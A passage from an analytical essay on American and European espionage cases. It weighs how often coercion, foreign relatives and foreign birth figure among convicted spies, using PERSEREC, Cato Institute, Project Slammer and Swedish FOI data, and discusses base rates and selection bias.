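Tumanova's is the only strong case in which Herbig and Wiskoff identify threats against relatives. One or more of the three unexplained cases, where coercion was a secondary motive, may have been similar. Even so, the end of the Iron Curtain would explain the disappearance of only one to four known cases over several decades. Szmolka's experience suggests that at least one Eastern European service was still approaching people through their relatives around 1980, when strong cases of coercion had already disappeared from the database.

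Other governments could also threaten relatives after 1990. By a count from Herbig's list, 22 of the 67 people in the recent cohort gave or tried to give information to China or Cuba. Many of them probably had no family in either country, but some did, and both governments had power over the people who lived there. But coders found no one in the cohort whose main motive was coercion. Either these governments had enough willing helpers or the public sources leave out the threats, and the fall of the Berlin Wall wouldn't explain either possibility.

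The explanation about homosexuality has a different weakness, which is that acceptance of homosexuality would not protect a man who was hiding an affair with a woman. Scarbeck's blackmailers used a woman, and Keyser still had such an affair to hide in the 2000s. In 2008 Herbig wrote more generally of "sexual blackmail scams".

Herbig and Wiskoff describe the KGB's interest in James Mintkenbaugh, a gay soldier whom a fellow sergeant had recruited in 1953. They report that the KGB believed military life at the time often left gay men alienated and wanting revenge, and that it asked Mintkenbaugh to look out for others like him. The KGB hoped to find resentment that would make people willing to spy, and Herbig and Wiskoff do not mention blackmail. Greater acceptance would have reduced that resentment too, but coders would have recorded the resentment as disgruntlement.

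For the 1980s, the large supply of volunteers still seems a better explanation. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter in a history of American counterintelligence, reports that the authorities arrested or otherwise stopped more than 60 Americans in that decade, most of whom acted alone and wanted money.

Coercion may also be a poor way to run a spy. A CIA study that Herbig quotes describes good handling as reassuring spies so they can keep working as long as possible. Herbig and Wiskoff report that Soviet handlers tried to get new recruits to accept money early, even those who said they didn't want it. A frightened and unwilling agent is harder to reassure and has more reason to go to the authorities. This can't be a firm rule, since Tumanova was arrested some nine years after she began, but it would help explain why coercion was uncommon even when the Iron Curtain was intact.

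None of these explanations covers the past decade, which PERSEREC's public counts do not include. Establishing whether pressure through relatives has remained rare would require the court records of later prosecutions.

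## Do foreign relatives or foreign birth predict spying?

Few American spies with relatives abroad were recorded as coerced. Of the 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 31 had known relatives abroad, but coders recorded coercion at any strength for only two of the 67. Even if both of those people had family abroad, at least 29 of the 31 spied with no recorded coercion. Coerced spies might still be expected to have family abroad, because a government can only threaten relatives it can reach.

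### Ties among the 67

Herbig splits foreign ties by whether the spy was a citizen by birth or by naturalization, and gives each count as a share of the whole cohort. The percentages below are shares of each column instead, which makes the two groups easier to compare.

| Began 1990–2015 | Born in the US (44) | Naturalized (23) | All 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known foreign relatives | 9 (20%) | 22 (96%) | 31 (46%) |
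| Known foreign connections | 19 (43%) | 20 (87%) | 39 (58%) |
| Known foreign cultural ties | 14 (32%) | 20 (87%) | 34 (51%) |
| Divided loyalties, any strength | 13 (30%) | 17 (74%) | 30 (45%) |

Naturalized citizens have ties abroad almost by definition, so we learn little about them from the first three rows. But chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one in the last row, 74% against 30%, only about one time in a thousand. Herbig does not cross-tabulate relatives with motives, but her totals imply that between 16 and 26 of the 31 people with relatives abroad had divided loyalties as a motive, and that at most two had coercion as a motive.

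Herbig's 2008 report cites five naturalized citizens in the Cuban ring in Florida as examples of agents whom Cuban intelligence sent into the United States. Their foreign birth was hardly a risk factor in the ordinary sense, since Cuban intelligence chose them before they settled there. If coders assigned divided loyalties to all five, excluding them would leave 12 of 18 naturalized spies with that motive, or 67%, which is still more than twice the native-born share.

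The larger share of naturalized citizens among recent spies explains a little under half of the rise in divided loyalties since the 1980s. In that decade, 8 of 12 naturalized spies and 10 of 62 native-born spies had this motive, or 24% overall. At those rates, the recent group of 23 naturalized and 44 native-born spies would have included about 22 with divided loyalties, or 33%. The actual number was 30, or 45%. Most of the remaining rise comes from native-born Americans, whose rate nearly doubled. Herbig also concludes that naturalized citizens are not the only cause of the rise.

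Two cases show that foreign ties can motivate or aid spying without any threat. Robert Kim, a civilian computer specialist at the Office of Naval Intelligence, had ties to South Korea that gave him a cause. He offered his services to South Korean officials and passed classified documents to a naval attaché. He and his brother also planned to copy a military computer system and sell it to the South Korean government. John Joungwoong Yai, a naturalized businessman, worked for North Korea for at least three years and took its money. He had no access to secrets but hoped to find sources through his Korean ties, so he tried to place young Koreans in jobs that would give them access.

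### What the missing answers hide

Herbig's row for relatives combines "no" and "unknown", and it contains 36 of the 67 people. An older article, Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, counts the two answers separately, which gives some idea of how the 36 might divide. It covers 148 Americans up to 1998 and was written for the Defense Security Service, then the Pentagon's agency for background investigations. It refers readers to Wood and Wiskoff for details of the database, so it evidently uses an earlier version of the same set of cases and is not independent evidence.

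| | Volunteers (88) | Recruited by family or friends (25) | Recruited by a foreign service (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign relatives | 29 (33%) | 8 (32%) | 21 (70%) |
| No foreign relatives | 29 (33%) | 4 (16%) | 6 (20%) |
| Unknown | 30 (34%) | 13 (52%) | 3 (10%) |

Of the 143 people in this table, 58 had foreign relatives, 39 had none, and the other 46 are unknown. The share with relatives is 41% if none of the unknowns had any, 60% if the unknowns are excluded, and 73% if all of them had some. Herbig's 46% for the recent cohort is a minimum, as the 41% is here.

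Foreign ties appear strongly linked to recruitment, with 70% of recruits having them against 33% of volunteers. Part of this gap may come from better records on recruits, since this information is missing for only three of them but for a third of the volunteers. Leaving out the unknowns narrows the gap to 78% against 50%, which would still be unusual by chance alone.

This is probably the best evidence that foreign services take an interest in people with family abroad. But the same article lists coercion as a motive for six of the 30 recruits, so at least 15 of the 21 who had foreign relatives were not coded as coerced. Fischer adds that in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment. In most cases, the relative also lived in or came from a friendly country. A relative can still matter indirectly, by giving a person reasons to travel, contacts, a language or a sympathy that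 a recruiter can use.

Changes over time also suggest that threats do not explain why many spies had relatives abroad. Coercion became much rarer between the first cohort and the last, but known relatives abroad remained almost as common, at 36 of 68 people in the first cohort and 31 of 67 in the last.

Trends in the other two ties are less reliable. The share of spies with cultural ties rises from 9% in the first cohort to 51% in the last, but in 2008 Herbig had found none among the 66 people then in the first cohort. By 2017 there were six, although only two people had been added to the cohort, so coders must have changed at least four older files. They also recorded cultural ties for only 5 of the 15 naturalized spies in that cohort. The most likely explanation is that some of the other ten also kept up the language and company of their home countries, but nobody writing about them in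 the 1950s or 1960s thought this worth mentioning.

### Why a share among spies is not a risk

That 46% of recent spies had relatives abroad does not mean that people with relatives abroad are likely to spy, or even that they are likelier to spy than their colleagues. If 46% of the whole workforce had relatives abroad, the trait would predict nothing. What counts is the base rate, the share of all staff who have the trait. The calculation is

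risk with relatives abroad ÷ average risk = share of spies with relatives abroad ÷ share of all staff with relatives abroad.

No published figure is known for the denominator of that fraction. Fischer writes that the share among spies was "substantially higher" than among cleared personnel, but gives no number for cleared personnel. The table below therefore uses two illustrative values, assuming that either 10% or 25% of cleared staff have relatives abroad. It also assumes a cleared workforce of four million, a round number close to recent official totals, and spreads the 67 spies evenly over the 26 years from 1990 to 2015.

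| | If 10% of staff have relatives abroad | If 25% do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compared with the average | 4.6 times | 1.85 times |
| Risk compared with staff without such relatives | 7.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Yearly risk, with relatives abroad | 1 in 335,000 | 1 in 839,000 |
| Yearly risk, without | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 2.2 million |

In the 10% case, 400,000 people have relatives abroad, and 31 of them begin spying over 26 years, or about 1.2 a year. That is an annual risk of roughly one in 335,000 per person, or about one in 11,000 over a thirty-year career. The risk is low despite a relative risk of 4.6 because the baseline risk is very small.

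These figures are illustrations and could be too high or too low. Many of the 67 had no clearance when they spied (13 of the 35 whose status Herbig knew in 2008), so the table overstates the risk among cleared staff. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (2021) reports that only about two-thirds of cleared people had access to secrets in 2019, and counting only those would raise each yearly risk by half. Undetected spies would raise it further. If there were ten undetected spies for every known one, the yearly risk for people with relatives abroad would still be about one in 33,500.

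The missing answers cause a different sort of error. Applicants for a clearance have to declare their relatives abroad, so a base rate taken from their forms would be fairly complete, but the figure for spies is not. Dividing the spies' figure by that base rate would therefore understate the link between foreign relatives and spying. At a base rate of 10%, the ratio would be 4.6 with Herbig's 46% and 6.0 with Fischer's 60%.

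### A base rate for foreign birth

Foreign birth is easier to count than foreign relatives. In *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON's Personnel Security*, Lo, Ciani and colleagues (2023) matched personnel files to security records for everyone in the Navy and Marine Corps between 2017 and 2019. Of the 551,352 active-duty members and reservists, 7.4% were not US citizens at birth.

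The 34% of recent spies who were naturalized is 4.6 times this 7.4%, coincidentally the same ratio as before. The comparison is poor because three-quarters of the recent spies were civilians, and some, like Yai, never held a job with access to secrets. The 7.4% also describes the sea services at the end of the period, and the share of foreign-born staff in intelligence agencies or defense firms may have been quite different then.

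The same study is more useful for its comparison of what happened to the two groups once they were in the system.

| Outcome, 2017–2019 | Not a citizen at birth | Citizen at birth |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice that officials intend to deny or revoke a clearance | 1.39% | 1.37% |
| Clearance denied or revoked | 0.56% | 0.52% |
| Access suspended | 0.59% | 0.62% |
| Security incident report | 2.51% | 2.56% |

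None of these differences is statistically significant, and with more than 28,000 foreign-born service members in the last two rows, a large one would have shown up. So foreign birth did not predict ordinary security trouble. This may not hold for espionage, because security incidents are far more common than spying and most have nothing to do with a foreign government. All of these people had also met the services' entry standards, so the result is weak evidence about unscreened foreign-born people.

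### The Cato Institute's count of 1,485 spies

The largest attempt to calculate spying rates by birthplace is *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It lists 1,485 people identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born, and 12 were of unknown origin.

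His dataset is much broader than PERSEREC's. It includes foreigners as well as citizens, people who stole from companies as well as from the government, and people still awaiting trial or on the run. He took the cases of spying on the government mainly from PERSEREC's own reports, so the two datasets overlap. He took the cases of spying on companies from lists of trade-secret prosecutions, and the export cases from government notices and press releases.

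Of the 1,485 people, 815, more than half, had broken the Arms Export Control Act, which regulates the sale of weapons and related information abroad. In 281 of these cases, the goods were meant for people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. Nowrasteh acknowledges that many of the 815 were not spies in any usual sense. He included them to avoid being selective, but he also gives results without them, which are better to use.

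To get a yearly rate, he added up the population for each of the 30 years and divided the total by the number of spies. The rates in the table's last two rows are calculated from his population totals and do not appear in the study.

| | Foreign-born | Native-born | Yearly rate, foreign-born | Yearly rate, native-born | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 890 | 583 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 13.1 million | 5.8 |
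| Without arms-export cases | 374 | 296 | 1 in 5.3 million | 1 in 25.8 million | 4.8 |
| "State" espionage, without arms | 135 | 139 | 1 in 14.8 million | 1 in 54.8 million | 3.7 |
| "Commercial" espionage, without arms | 239 | 157 | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 48.6 million | 5.8 |

The foreign-born are overrepresented in every row, more so in commercial cases than in cases of spying on the government, where native-born Americans slightly outnumber them. Part of this difference must come from the clearance system, since many secret government jobs are open only to citizens, while a company can share its trade secrets with anyone it hires.

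The "commercial" label is misleading, though. Nowrasteh counts 396 commercial spies after excluding arms cases, but elsewhere he counts only 246 people whose victim was a company, a university or a hospital. The other 150 or so seem to be mostly people who broke trade embargoes or smuggled goods. That would explain why 52 of the 239 foreign-born commercial spies were born in Iran, since people with no family or business links to Iran rarely have occasion to break the embargo against it. For economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, the crimes closest to spying on a firm, Nowrasteh distinguishes only between people born in China, who have made up about half of the total since 2010, and everyone else.

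Nowrasteh's population figures for the foreign-born are also a problem, because he adds every temporary visitor to the residents, so a tourist who stays a week counts as much as an immigrant who stays all year. His totals imply about 66 million foreign-born people a year, although the number of foreign-born residents never reached 50 million in this period. Counting only residents would raise the foreign-born spying rate considerably, perhaps nearly doubling it, although some of the spies were visitors. The method also distorts comparisons between countries. People born in Britain, France and Japan come out as less likely to spy than native-born Americans, but these countries send many tourists, which lowers their calculated rates.

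A bigger weakness is that both populations include children, pensioners and millions of workers who never handle a secret. If the foreign-born are overrepresented in technical jobs with access to trade secrets, as they are at many AI companies, they would appear more often in these cases even if they were no more inclined to steal than their colleagues. The ratio of 5.8 therefore does not separate opportunity from inclination, and any bias in whom prosecutors choose to charge could also affect it.

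Finally, the study cannot show why anyone spied, because it does not code for motive or relatives. Nowrasteh also assumed that foreign-born spies worked for their home countries unless the record indicated otherwise. His figures for which countries benefited therefore partly assume the link between birth and loyalty that a reader might use them to test.

### Are foreign ties a useful warning sign?

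American security rules have treated relatives abroad as a warning sign since at least 1953. That year's executive order on federal employment, which Herbig describes in her 2008 report, required investigators to check whether someone could be coerced through pressure on relatives overseas. The U.S. Army has posted an older version of the clearance guidelines, which lists close family in a foreign country as a possible ground for refusing a clearance and refers to "coercion, exploitation, or pressure". A later wording, copied into a thread called *Foreign Influence* on a forum for clearance holders, also mentions a person's "desire to help" a foreign person, group or country.

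The case data support the newer reason far better, with 30 recent spies fitting it and only two fitting the older one. The rule can be defended for either reason, because the same question about relatives picks up both concerns, but the reason affects what an investigator should ask next. If the concern is a threat, the investigator needs to know where the relatives live and what the government there could do to them. If the concern is loyalty, the applicant's own attachments matter more, and these may have nothing to do with relatives. At least four of the 13 native-born spies with divided loyalties had no known family abroad.

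Defenders can also argue that coercion is rare because the rule works. RAND, a research organization that often works for the government, notes in a paper on clearances that agencies may weigh an applicant's relatives in certain foreign countries even when the applicant has done nothing wrong. If officials turn away the people whose families are most exposed, few of those who remain will ever face such a threat, and the rule will look unnecessary even though it works. The data can't refute this argument, and the best available reply is weak. Coercion was not the main motive of any of the 13 recent spies who had no clearance in Herbig's 2008 count, but zero out of 13 is compatible with a true share of up to about 21%.

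The main argument against the warning sign is that it does little to narrow the search. In the 10% example, it flags 400,000 people to catch 31 spies in 26 years and misses the other 36. Defenders answer that any single trait would do badly at predicting something so rare. Debt and resentment at work are also common, and most people who have them never spy. That is true, but it only justifies asking a few more questions about a relative abroad, not refusing someone on that ground alone.

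Extra questions about foreign ties also have drawbacks. Herbig points out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government badly needed speakers of languages that American schools seldom taught, and immigrants were the obvious candidates. Security Magazine, summarizing an official report for 2016, describes intelligence agencies struggling to clear people with rare skills because their foreign associations took time to investigate. RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* warns that some of the questions and guidelines could contribute to bias.

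Defenders can respond that, in the Navy figures, foreign-born service members lost their clearances no more often than others. But a 2024 PERSEREC study of 437,162 people from across the Defense Department found weak but statistically significant links between race or ethnicity and clearance outcomes, including how long decisions took. That study covered race, ethnicity and gender, not birthplace, so it doesn't overturn the Navy result. Neither study could count people who never applied because they expected their families to be held against them.

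Asking about particular countries instead of foreign ties in general could avoid some of the drawbacks. In Nowrasteh's figures, excluding the arms cases, the yearly rate is 1 in 168,000 for people born in Iran and 1 in 5.1 million for people born in India, so "foreign-born" combines groups with very different rates. But a rule based on country of birth would also miss many spies. Of the 175 people he lists as spying for China, 63 were born elsewhere, including 42 in the United States.

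## How much coercion could the case files miss?

Coders found coercion, at any strength, in the files of two (3%) of the 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015. That share covers only spies whom the authorities identified and whose cases became public. It does not measure how often foreign governments threaten people, or how often the people they threaten give in. It could also be wrong for all spies, because the known cases are not a random sample. This selection bias matters most when a trait affects who gets caught, as coercion may well do.

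### What can happen after a threat

PERSEREC's database lists only offenders, so it leaves out people who were pressured to spy but committed no offense. If a foreign intelligence officer tells an engineer with access to secrets that her brother will go to prison unless she copies some files, she might refuse and tell nobody, report the threat to her employer, or resign so that she has nothing left to give. None of these is an offense. The database omits Janos Szmolka for the same reason. He worked for the FBI after Hungarian intelligence put pressure on him through his mother.

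If a person complies with coercion, nobody may ever find out. NCISA History (2019) describes Roy Rhodes, an American sergeant who was caught in a trap involving a woman in Moscow. He complied, stopped in 1953, and went unnoticed until a defector exposed him in 1957. Without the defector, he might never have appeared in any list of espionage cases.

The authorities may also catch a spy and keep the case secret. A spy whom a foreign service still trusts can become a double agent and feed it false information, and a trial would end that deception. Herbig and Wiskoff describe a long period in which American officials often preferred to "neutralize" spies rather than prosecute them. Under a secret 1954 agreement, the CIA alone decided whether to refer an employee suspected of a crime, including espionage, to the Justice Department. President Ford ended the arrangement in 1976.

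Norman Rees, who passed oil-industry information to the Soviets from 1942 to 1971, became a double agent after the FBI uncovered him. He killed himself when he learned that the press was about to name him.

The published cases contain little evidence of double agents, although The Moscow Times' *A New Style of Turncoat*, a newspaper summary of PERSEREC's 2008 report, links the policy of turning spies to the 22% who served no time in prison. In the 2017 edition, 22% of those who began spying between 1947 and 1979 served no time, and Herbig lists what happened to 14 people in that cohort who were not sentenced to prison at trial. Five defected, four killed themselves, two won a discharge, and the other three died, received immunity or left in a prisoner exchange. None is listed as a double agent, and Rees is presumably among the suicides. If the policy worked, the successful cases would be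 the least likely to become public.

Finally, the engineer may plead guilty to a lesser charge, such as improper storage of documents. Herbig explains that prosecutors accept such pleas in exchange for information, because they lack evidence, or to keep secret methods out of court. PERSEREC can still include her, but the plea doesn't require anyone to establish why she took the documents. If the news coverage doesn't mention her brother either, a coder will probably record some other motive.

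With so many ways out, the same count is compatible with very different amounts of pressure. The numbers below are invented.

| | Threats common, few people yield | Threats rare, most people yield |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive a threat | 200 | 12 |
| Refuse, report or resign | 190 | 2 |
| Comply | 10 | 10 |
| Become publicly known as spies | 3 | 3 |
| Have the threat in their public file | 2 | 2 |

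Coders would find two coerced spies whether 5% of people yield, as in the left column, or 83% do, as in the right. The decline in coercion since the 1970s is ambiguous for the same reason. Foreign services may have made fewer threats, or people may have become more willing to report them. For example, a gay employee who no longer had to hide his sexuality could report a blackmailer to his security office without losing his career.

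### Hidden threats and invented ones

A coerced spy who reaches court has a strong reason not to mention the coercion if the threatened relatives still live within the foreign government's reach. Handlers can also influence what a spy tells investigators long after the spying has ended. Ben-Ami Kadish, who gave Army documents to Israel until 1985, telephoned his former handler after his arrest in 2008. According to Herbig, the handler told him to lie to the FBI, and at first he did. Kadish had acted out of loyalty, and Herbig mentions no threat. A handler would presumably have more influence over a spy whose relatives lived in the handler's country.

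Officials may also leave threats out of public accounts. Herbig warns that public accounts of how the authorities detected a spy can be vague or even doctored to protect their methods. She is writing about detection, not motive, but a prosecutor who wanted to protect a spy's relative abroad could also omit a threat.

Some spies may have been pressured without knowing it. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, describes how unscrupulous services create a crisis in a target's life, for instance by running up gambling debts. They may do the same to a relative and then offer spying as the way to solve the relative's problem. A coder who knew only about the debt would record money as the motive, and one who knew only about the relative would probably record ingratiation. Herbig's count of spies who began during a financial crisis doesn't show whether a foreign service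 had caused any of the crises.

The choice of categories can also hide coercion. Taylor and Snow put nearly all motives under money, ideology, ingratiation or disgruntlement, with no main category for coercion, but the 1988 Sandia study had one for "entrapment and fear".

Case files can also overstate coercion, because offenders who want leniency may lie about their motives. William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee, sold a satellite manual to a Soviet officer for $3,000 and then wrote to the agency claiming the sale was a double-agent ploy. He eventually confessed to acting out of spite. Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst in Tai Shen Kuo's ring, denied at trial that money was his motive and blamed alcohol and gambling, although an FBI camera had filmed Kuo putting a bundle of bills in Bergersen's shirt pocket. Neither man claimed that anyone had threatened him, but a private threat would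 make a better excuse because it would be harder to disprove than either of these stories.

Few invented threats seem to have reached the database. Coders found no coercion among the 94 volunteers in the 2002 edition, although a volunteer would struggle to make such a story believable. False claims could also have inflated the recent share by at most 3 percentage points, because only 3% of recent cases were coded as coerced. If one of the two recent coercion cases were an invention, the true share would be 1.5%. If just three of the other 65 people had concealed a threat, it would be 7.5%.

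### What convicted spies told interviewers

Long interviews should reveal some of the threats that newspapers missed. Project Slammer was the main American attempt to conduct them. MITRE, a research organization, later analyzed the data. According to its summary, *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, staff from eight federal agencies interviewed 45 convicted spies between 1985 and 1998, for an average of 14 hours each. They also spoke to 38 relatives, co-workers and other associates of 26 of the spies.

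The original proposal, which the CIA released in 2010 as *Understanding Espionage*, took its method from FBI interviews with serial murderers. It predicted that some prisoners would refuse to take part and others would deliberately mislead the interviewers, so it proposed checking their accounts with spouses and colleagues. Subjects had to have exhausted their appeals and would receive immunity from further prosecution for the offense. These conditions would reduce the temptation to invent a threat. They would do less to encourage a prisoner to disclose a real one, since American immunity does not protect relatives abroad, and a spouse might keep quiet for the same reason.

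The selection was also narrower than PERSEREC's. Only convicted spies serving their sentences qualified, which excluded defectors and anyone the government had quietly turned. The agencies then nominated cases, a working group chose among them, and each prisoner had to agree.

The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) gives early results from a group of spies who were all men, most of whom had volunteered by approaching the foreign service themselves. They described how their options had narrowed until spying seemed reasonable, and said they had seen no easier way out. Because most of the men who said this were volunteers, a spy's feeling of having had no choice is poor evidence that anyone forced him. The report's list of how the men saw their situation when they began does not include threats by a foreign service, but one would expect few such threats in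 a group made up mostly of volunteers.

Some subjects in the report wanted security briefings to warn people that in time "glamour turns to threat". It is unclear from the report whether the threat comes from the handler or from the risk of arrest. If it comes from the handler, coercion may keep people spying who began for other reasons. Other subjects had thought about turning themselves in but did not know how to do it without severe punishment, and even asking seemed too dangerous. A coerced spy would face the same obstacle and might keep complying, undetected, after he wanted to stop.

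The inconsistent questions and loose definitions that Herbig and Wiskoff criticized are a particular problem for studying coercion. If interviewers asked only some prisoners directly about threats, the others' silence is weak evidence that they weren't threatened. One interviewer could also have counted a handler's hint about a relative as pressure while another ignored it.

The project's staffing may have caused some of the inconsistency. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer* (1988), a memo about managing the project, mentions that the team members all had full-time jobs elsewhere. The director also wanted to limit interviews by journalists and independent researchers, in case those interviews made his own less effective.

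The material may still be useful. MITRE reduced 2,006 variables to 679 usable ones, and the FBI, which owns the data, has opened the raw material to approved researchers. A researcher could count how many of the 45 spies described a threat and compare the result with PERSEREC's coding of the same people. At a rate of 3%, the expected number of coerced spies among the 45 is only one or two. The comparison could correct the recorded motives of known spies, but it would still miss spies who were never caught.

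### How far could the true share be from 3%?

The effect of missing spies depends on one ratio, *r*: the chance that a coerced spy enters the data, divided by the chance that any other spy does. Suppose there are *C* coerced spies and *N* others, and that a fraction *q* of the others become known. The data will then contain *qN* of the others and *rqC* of the coerced. Dividing the second number by the first gives the observed odds of coercion, *r* × *C*/*N*, so

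true odds = observed odds ÷ *r*.

The observed odds of coercion are 2 to 65, or about 0.031. If coerced spies are a tenth as likely as others to enter the data, the true odds are about 0.31, which means about 24% of spies were coerced (0.31 ÷ 1.31).

| Chance of entering the data, relative to other spies (*r*) | True share of coerced spies |
|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 1.5% |
| Equally likely | 3% |
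| Half as likely | 6% |
| A quarter as likely | 11% |
| A tenth as likely | 24% |
| About 1/32 as likely | 50% |

The fraction *q* cancels out. If coerced spies are caught at the same rate as other spies, the 3% share is unbiased, even if the authorities catch only one spy in a hundred. The claim that most spies are never caught therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the database understates coercion.

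Hidden motives need a different correction, because these spies are already among the 67. If coders recognized only half of the coerced spies in the files, the true number is four of 67, or 6%. If coerced spies were also half as likely as others to appear in the files, their true share among all spies would be about 11%.

The formula doesn't work for coercion as a strong motive, because the recent cohort has no such cases and the result is zero at any ratio. Applying it instead to the 4.4% upper limit for chance variation raises that limit to about 31% at a ratio of one tenth.

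### What would justify a ratio?

Part of the ratio can be estimated from existing figures. Many volunteers are caught when they first offer their services, because the authorities watch embassies and run stings. Coerced spies don't have to make that first approach. In the 2002 edition, the authorities stopped about 36 of the 94 volunteers before they passed anything, but only one of the 32 people whom a foreign service had recruited.

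If all eight coerced spies in that edition delivered something, leaving out the 39 people who never did raises the coerced share from 8 of 150 (5.3%) to 8 of 111 (7.2%). A ratio of about 0.7 would have the same effect.

Other reasons for a low ratio are plausible but unquantified. Charney and Irvin call coercion the least reliable way to recruit a spy, because someone who mainly wants to escape punishment will do as little as possible and try to break free. A spy who does little leaves fewer traces. Coerced spies may also have no unexplained money, whereas about half of the 84 people who spied mainly for money in the 2002 edition spent noticeably beyond their means. Having no unexplained money is probably only a small advantage in avoiding detection in the recent cohort, where most spies received nothing.

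On the other hand, a coerced spy who wants to break free may confess, and confessions account for 9 of the 107 known methods of detection in the recent cohort. If coerced spies confess more readily than others, the ratio could even be above one. But if the authorities reward a confession with immunity and secrecy, the case may never become public, which would lower the ratio again.

A ratio of one half therefore seems easy to believe. A ratio of one tenth would require several strong effects combined, such as 0.7 for the missing first approach, 0.5 for doing little and 0.3 for secret settlements. Only the 0.7 comes from data. A 24% share can't be excluded, but nothing in the published cases supports it.

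A better estimate would need a list that included spies whether or not they were noticed at home, such as a foreign service's own files. Suppose such a list contained 100 willing spies, 20 of them already publicly known, and 10 coerced spies, one of them publicly known. Coerced spies would then be half as likely as willing ones to become publicly known (10% versus 20%).

One partial list of this kind comes from the Venona project, which deciphered Soviet cables from the Second World War and found codenames for about 350 cooperating Americans. Only a handful of convictions followed in the 1950s. But those spies predate PERSEREC's main period, and Herbig and Wiskoff describe many of them as idealists, so the list may include too few coerced people for a comparison.

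A researcher with a security clearance could also measure how common coercion is in classified American espionage cases and publish the percentage without naming anyone. This would test whether coerced spies are more likely than others to end up in a secret file, though it would still miss spies whom nobody has detected.

None of this would measure how often foreign services make threats. That would require reports from staff who refused, recording what the foreign service threatened to do, to whom, and how the employee responded. Agencies that require staff to report foreign approaches should have such records. Individual refusals sometimes become public, as Szmolka's did, but PERSEREC's public tables can't be used to count refusals because they cover only offenders. Even a complete set of reports would leave out people who refused and told no one. An anonymous survey of staff would probably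 be the only way to estimate their number.

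## Do datasets from Europe and from private companies show the same motives?

Money is the most visible motive among convicted spies in Europe, as it is in PERSEREC's tables, but coercion is more prominent in Estonian cases than in American ones. Much less is known about why people steal from companies and universities. One review of cases linked to China suggests that career advancement is a motive, at least in thefts from universities.

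### Seventy convictions in Europe

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), a government research institute, has studied European spies at least twice. The earlier study, by Michael Jonsson and Jakob Gustafsson, looked at the years 2010 to 2021. It covered 62 people, 42 of whom had been convicted of espionage, according to FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022). *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) modelled its analysis of the court convictions on the large American studies. Like American spies, the convicted Europeans were mostly middle-aged men. Most of them worked outside defense and intelligence agencies. Russia was by far the main instigator, and laws and court outcomes varied a good deal from country to country.

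The later study, *Spies Among Us* (2026), by Elina Elveborg Lindskog and colleagues, covers 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. Three Swedish intelligence and security services commissioned it. Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex* reports that the researchers used open sources and interviewed prosecutors and journalists in the countries involved. The interviews are an advantage over PERSEREC's method, which relies on documents, because a prosecutor may know of a threat that never reached the newspapers. Russia was behind 47 of the 70 cases, and China came second with six.

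The researchers describe money, ideology, pressure and dissatisfaction with an employer as motives, much the same as in the Cold War. They found nobody who had been blackmailed over a drug or alcohol problem. But Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that some of the 70 were recruited through coercion, often with threats. Neither article gives a number.

An unsigned summary of the study on the website Breached.company describes one of these cases, in which Russia coerced an Estonian officer into spying after a fabricated rape allegation there. It also reports that 41 of the 70 (59%) received money, which is the closest figure to a motive count. Only about a third of PERSEREC's recent cohort were paid.

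Payment is a poor measure of motive because many of the Americans who wanted money never got it, and a handler may pay someone who is spying for another reason.

The summary's occupation figures may not cover all 70 spies. It gives 72.6% in civilian jobs and 16.1% in military service. No whole number of people out of 70 produces either percentage, but 45 and 10 out of 62 produce both. The figures may come from the earlier FOI study, which had 62 people, or the researchers may have known the occupations of only 62 of the 70.

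Motives also seem to differ by region. According to the same summary, money and personal dissatisfaction are more common motives in Western Europe, while loyalty to Russia is more common in the east, especially among Russian speakers in the Baltic states. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar who was not involved in the study, considers ideology less important. He told Science Norway that money and the thrill of involvement matter most, and that recruiters are good at making people feel valued. His view and FOI's are compatible if loyalty matters mainly in the few places where many people have ties to Russia.

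PERSEREC's tables on American spies show a roughly similar mixture of motives. Since 1990, money and divided loyalties have been about equally common as main motives, and ego has been common as a secondary one. Comparing the percentages more closely would be risky because the European total depends heavily on one small country.

### Why so many of the cases are Estonian

Estonia, with 1.3 million people, has 19 of the 70 convictions, and Germany, with about 84 million, has eight. Estonia has roughly 150 times as many convictions per inhabitant as Germany.

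Proximity to Russia can't fully explain Estonia's high conviction rate. Latvia also borders Russia but has only six convictions, and Lithuania, which borders the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and Russia's ally Belarus, has only seven. Estonia's rate per inhabitant is about five times Latvia's and six times Lithuania's.

Convictions were even more concentrated in the earlier FOI study. The Geopost's *Out of the shadows* reports that the three Baltic states accounted for nearly two-thirds of the study's convictions and Estonia alone for half. The researchers thought these states had more convictions because they wanted to show that the threat is real and that they can catch and convict spies, not because Russia was targeting them that much more heavily.

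Other countries may have as many spies but prosecute fewer of them. Fitzwilliam (2024), in *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies*, contrasts the bold approach of Finland and the Baltic states with greater reticence elsewhere. Røseth adds that many countries' laws date from a time when the police almost had to catch a spy in the act, which is hard when spies send everything through encrypted apps.

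The Estonian count is also incomplete, or at least uses narrower rules than others. *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019), from the Tallinn think tank ICDS, counted 20 convictions of Russian spies in the country since 2009. *Spies Among Us* has only 19, though it is supposed to cover five more years. The investigative journalism site VSquare counted at least 12 people convicted in a three-year period, most of them the sort who photograph barracks or note the times of border patrols. If FOI left out some of these minor agents, it may have missed the people Russia is most likely to have threatened.

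Uneven prosecution can change the European share of coerced spies without any change in what Russia does. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of Estonia's convicted spies were coerced and 3% of everyone else's:

| Estonian convictions | Other convictions | Coerced share of the total |
|---|---|---|
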